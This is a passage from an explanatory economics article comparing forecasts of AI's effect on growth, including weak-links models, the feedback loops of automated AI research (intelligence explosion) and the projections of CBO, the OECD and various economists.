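| 50 | 1.1% | 21% higher |
| Eventually | 1.0% | 26% higher |

Doubling the number of researchers doubles growth at first, but the boost fades because the extra researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Research effort would have to grow 6 percent a year to keep growth at 2 percent. If agents doubled researchers' productivity once, growth would therefore rise temporarily, but it could stay higher for as long as the agents kept improving.

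The size of the boost also depends on how much growth comes from research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett cite a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that private companies' research added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. They estimate that public research added about as much. Together, these contributions equal half of the growth in total factor productivity over the period, but only a fifth of the growth in labor productivity.

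On these figures, doubling the effectiveness of all American research would add about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth at first. If research caused all of the growth in total factor productivity, as Bloom and colleagues assume, the doubling would add about 0.8 points. AI companies do only a small part of the country's research, so a doubling at those companies alone would add much less, unless their discoveries also speed up other work.

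### How AI research reaches the rest of the economy

Better AI research could make software cheaper, help scientists in other fields, or produce AI that does other people's jobs.

Cheaper software can add surprisingly little. Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if the tasks that software does, about 2 percent of GDP, became infinitely productive. The economy would still need food, buildings and nurses, and people could not eat the extra software. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". If infinitely productive tasks make up a share s of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by

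(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from infinitely productive software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3. At that value, even AI that did all cognitive work with infinite productivity would raise output by less than a fifth. But the calculation holds everything else constant, so it leaves out any extra machines that people would buy with their higher incomes and anything they would invent with the help of unlimited software.

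Discovery in other fields could add more, but much of that research is physical. Erdil and Barnett judged that only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do required abstract reasoning alone. The others included preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. If all 14 tasks took equal time and AI did those six instantly, research would go 1.75 times as fast. If every field gained that much, US growth would rise by about 0.3 percentage points at first. AI might also help scientists choose better experiments, which would raise this figure.

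GDP would not measure all the benefits of automated research. A commenter on *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a forum post replying to Erdil and Barnett, points out that a cure for cancer would probably be worth far more to humanity than its economic value.

AI that does jobs outside research could have the largest effect, because the economy spends much more on labor than on research. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1 percent more labor raises US output by about 0.6 percent, roughly five times the eventual effect of 1 percent more research. At that rate, AI that did the work of an extra 10 percent of the workforce would raise output by about 6 percent. Even with the estimates of Bloom and colleagues, a 1 percent increase in research has only about half the effect of a 1 percent increase in labor.

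### Would AI automate research first?

Erdil and Barnett conclude that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work. They also expect ordinary work to be automated first, because fully replacing a researcher requires AI to use computers, coordinate with colleagues, manage long projects and often handle equipment. They argue that by the time AI can do all that, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

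The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

The forum reply gives several reasons why AI companies may automate their own research early. AI researchers are expensive, so replacing them is worthwhile even if the first capable agents cost a lot to run. The companies know the work well and have years of records to train on. Few regulations require a person to do the research. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones.

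So far, events fit the reply better. By August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of the measured work in model development at Anthropic, while most companies in the executives' survey reported no effect from AI on their productivity. Erdil and Barnett also argued that automating parts of research had brought only marginal gains. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast is evidence against that for at least one company. But AI research happens mostly on computers, so its early automation is weak evidence of how soon AI will run a biology laboratory.

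Erdil and Barnett could still be right about where the economic value lies. Suppose AI will eventually raise output by 18 percent by doing cognitive work, and automated AI research makes this happen two years sooner. The economy gains 18 percent of GDP in each of those two years. All of that extra output comes from automating ordinary work, but automated research brings it forward, so counting only the output of researchers would miss this contribution.

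According to the forum reply, research on AI, chips and weapons could matter more for national power than for growth, so governments may push to automate it first even if other uses would produce more income.

### When would the feedback speed itself up?

If AI does the research that improves AI, each improvement provides more research labor for the next one. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work out when this would make progress accelerate. They assume AI can do all AI research and computing power stays fixed.

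In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software. The same computers can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

If the second doubling takes only three papers, however, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. The third doubling takes four and a half papers, which four researchers write in just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so in the model an unlimited number of doublings would fit into eight months. In reality, physical limits would eventually stop the process.

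Eth and Davidson summarize this with r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. Each doubling of software takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the idea production function, r is λ ÷ h, so the values that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy give an r of only about a third. Acceleration therefore requires ideas for better AI software to run out much more slowly than ideas in general.

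Eth and Davidson report estimates by Epoch AI that suggest they may:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson rely most on computer vision, where estimates of r range from 0.8 to 2.4, which allows for both outcomes. Preliminary work suggested that r was at least as high for language models. These estimates measure research effort by the number of researchers in a field, which ignores changes in their skill and in the computing power they had.

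That omission could reverse the answer. Suppose experiments account for 45 percent of research effort, the weight Redwood Research uses, and their number stays fixed. Doubling software efficiency then multiplies research effort by 2^0.55 instead of 2, so an r of 1.4 has the same effect as an r of 0.77. Erdil and Barnett think a shortage of experiments would probably end the acceleration before software became ten times more efficient. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments need less computing power. They similarly argue that training runs for new models, which can take months, could get shorter.

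Progress could be fast for a while even if r is below 1. If software doubles in the first month after full automation and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in the first ten months, about as fast as better software and more computing power together improve AI today. If r is 3 instead, those four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

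Feedback loops that extend beyond software could also speed up growth. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, whose work Jones and Tonetti cite, study how advances in one kind of technology speed up research in others, and how a larger economy pays for more research. For example, better software might help engineers design better chips, which would run more AI researchers. Suppose r for software is 0.7, but each doubling of software also leads to half a doubling of computing power. Each doubling of software then adds one and a half doublings to the AI workforce, which raises the combined r to 1.05, just above the 1 needed for progress to accelerate. But factories take years to build, so this loop would run more slowly than one involving software alone.

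### What happens while some tasks still need people?

Jones and Tonetti include this feedback in a model of the whole economy. In their model, automation raises output, higher output pays for more ideas, and new ideas make machines better at more tasks. People improve at the remaining tasks by only 0.5 percent a year, so those tasks limit growth in the rest of the economy.

The model's speed is based on measurements of past automation. Machines did 33 percent of tasks in the US private sector in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, subsequent growth in total factor productivity would have been at least 87 percent lower.

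Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on a measure of the strength of the loop, approximately

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3%

The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and 3 percent is the growth rate of total output. Growth eventually stabilizes if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. At the private sector's historical automation rate of 1.7 percent, Φ is about 1 (0.95 in the exact calculation). If machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, the automation rate would be 4 percent and Φ would be about 2.

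In the historical case, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. People are 13 percent richer in 2060 than they would have been if growth had stayed at 2 percent. In the computer case, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (No real economy can produce an infinite income, so the model must break down before then.)

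The last few tasks matter a great deal in the long run. If 5 percent of tasks always needed people, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3, infinite productivity at the other 95 percent would make output only about 3.6 times higher. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improved at the remaining 5 percent. But Jones and Tonetti find that, in the historical case, it would be about 75 years before anyone could tell whether such tasks existed.

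The measurement behind these results is weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". Growth in their model depends mainly on the gap between machines' and people's yearly improvement. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

The model also automates research and ordinary production at the same pace. It therefore can't represent an AI company that automates its own research years before AI can do most other jobs, which is the situation Eth and Davidson worry about.

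Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) says growth would accelerate once machines had taken over the vast majority of weak links, but expects the time this takes to delay the large gains. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that Jones's scenarios automate work too late, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint on growth. Both sides could accept the same formula. If AI and robots can soon do nearly every task, few weak links remain and growth can take off.

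### The forecasts side by side

In a low early estimate, the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect (about 4.6 percent) by the average cost saving on those tasks (about 14 percent), which gave a total gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade.

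Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much. They used the same formula with different inputs, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. For example, if AI affects 28 percent of tasks and saves 25 percent of their cost, the gain is 7 percent over ten years. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2025 that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in the countries best placed to use it, such as the United States and Britain.

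The forecast from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for Congress, is closer to Acemoglu's. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* reports that CBO expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth between 2026 and 2036. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average GDP growth of 1.8 percent a year from 2027. CBO expects slow growth in the labor supply to offset part of the benefit from AI.

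For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. In every group, including employees of AI companies, the median forecast was GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-term forecasts. Most respondents expected much better AI by 2030 but not explosive growth. Economists gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress, in which respondents predicted much larger changes.

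According to the Chinese news article *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), Jason Furman expects annual labor productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent, not to the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

| Forecast | Date | Period | Result | Does it include automated research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Ten years | Under 0.1 points a year added to total factor productivity growth | No |
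| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Ten years | 0.7 points a year added to total factor productivity growth | No |
| OECD | 2025 | Ten years | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year added to labor productivity growth | No |
| Erdil and Barnett | 2025 | After broad automation | Growth perhaps ten times today's rate, or higher | Yes, in a minor role |
| Tamkin and McCrory | Revised January 2026 | Ten years | About 1 point a year added to labor productivity growth | No |
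| CBO | February 2026 | 2026–2036 | 0.1 points a year added to productivity growth | No separate figure |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Survey ended February 2026 | Medium to long term | GDP growth of 2.5% a year | Left to each respondent |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical case | March 2026 | To 2075 | Growth in income per person reaches 2.5% | Yes |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer case | March 2026 | To 2040 | Growth in income per person approaches 10% | Yes |
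| Furman | July 2026 | No date given | Labor productivity growth of about 2.5% a year | No separate figure |
| Bayesian Investor | July 2026 | By 2040 | Growth of at least 30% a year | No separate figure |

The forecasts measure different things, so they are only roughly comparable. The lower ones differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how many tasks AI will affect, how much it will save on each, and how quickly companies will adopt it. They mostly count the benefit of AI doing existing work more cheaply. Adding the 0.3 percentage points from the medical research example would, for a few years, quadruple the boost CBO forecasts, but growth would still be within the range of the last few decades.

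The much higher forecasts depend on AI taking over nearly all work and on each improvement helping to bring about the next. Jones and Tonetti include automated research in both of their cases and get very different results, so including it isn't enough by itself to produce a high forecast. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that most economists who study AI's effects leave out recursive self-improvement, while most work on explosive growth ignores the practical constraints of running an AI company.

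### How have the forecasts fared?

Acemoglu's estimate implies a total gain of less than 0.2 percent in its first two years. Furman guesses that AI has added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, and Bick and colleagues' survey suggested a gain of up to 1.3 percent by August 2025. If either is right, Acemoglu's forecast was too low. But in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on national productivity still appears small, and they attribute the recent pickup mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. National statistics are too noisy to detect a difference of half a percent.

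Some newer forecasts already rely on old information about AI. CBO (2026) completed its economic projections in early December 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute finished its survey in February 2026, both before Anthropic's staff reported fourfold gains from Mythos Preview. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of CBO, would now assume a boost of more than 0.1 points, but told Columbia Gorge News, "I don't think anybody can know" the real number.

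Jones and Tonetti also lowered their estimate of how much higher output would be by 2060 in the historical case, from 19 percent to 13 percent. Their computer case has not matched the economy so far. It starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, but CBO estimates that US GDP grew only 1.9 percent in 2025. Jones and Tonetti present this case as an extreme, so the mismatch is not evidence against their model, but it makes growth of 6 percent by 2030 look unlikely.

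A few more years of GDP data will not show whether CBO's estimate of the boost from AI is right. CBO sees a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5 and 3.9 percent, a range 34 times as wide as the boost. The most dramatic forecasts are easier to test. For growth to rise steadily from 2 percent in 2026 to 30 percent in 2040, the growth rate would have to increase by about a fifth every year and pass 4 percent by 2030. If growth is slower than that, it could still surge to 30 percent by 2040, but the rise in the 2030s would have to be steeper.
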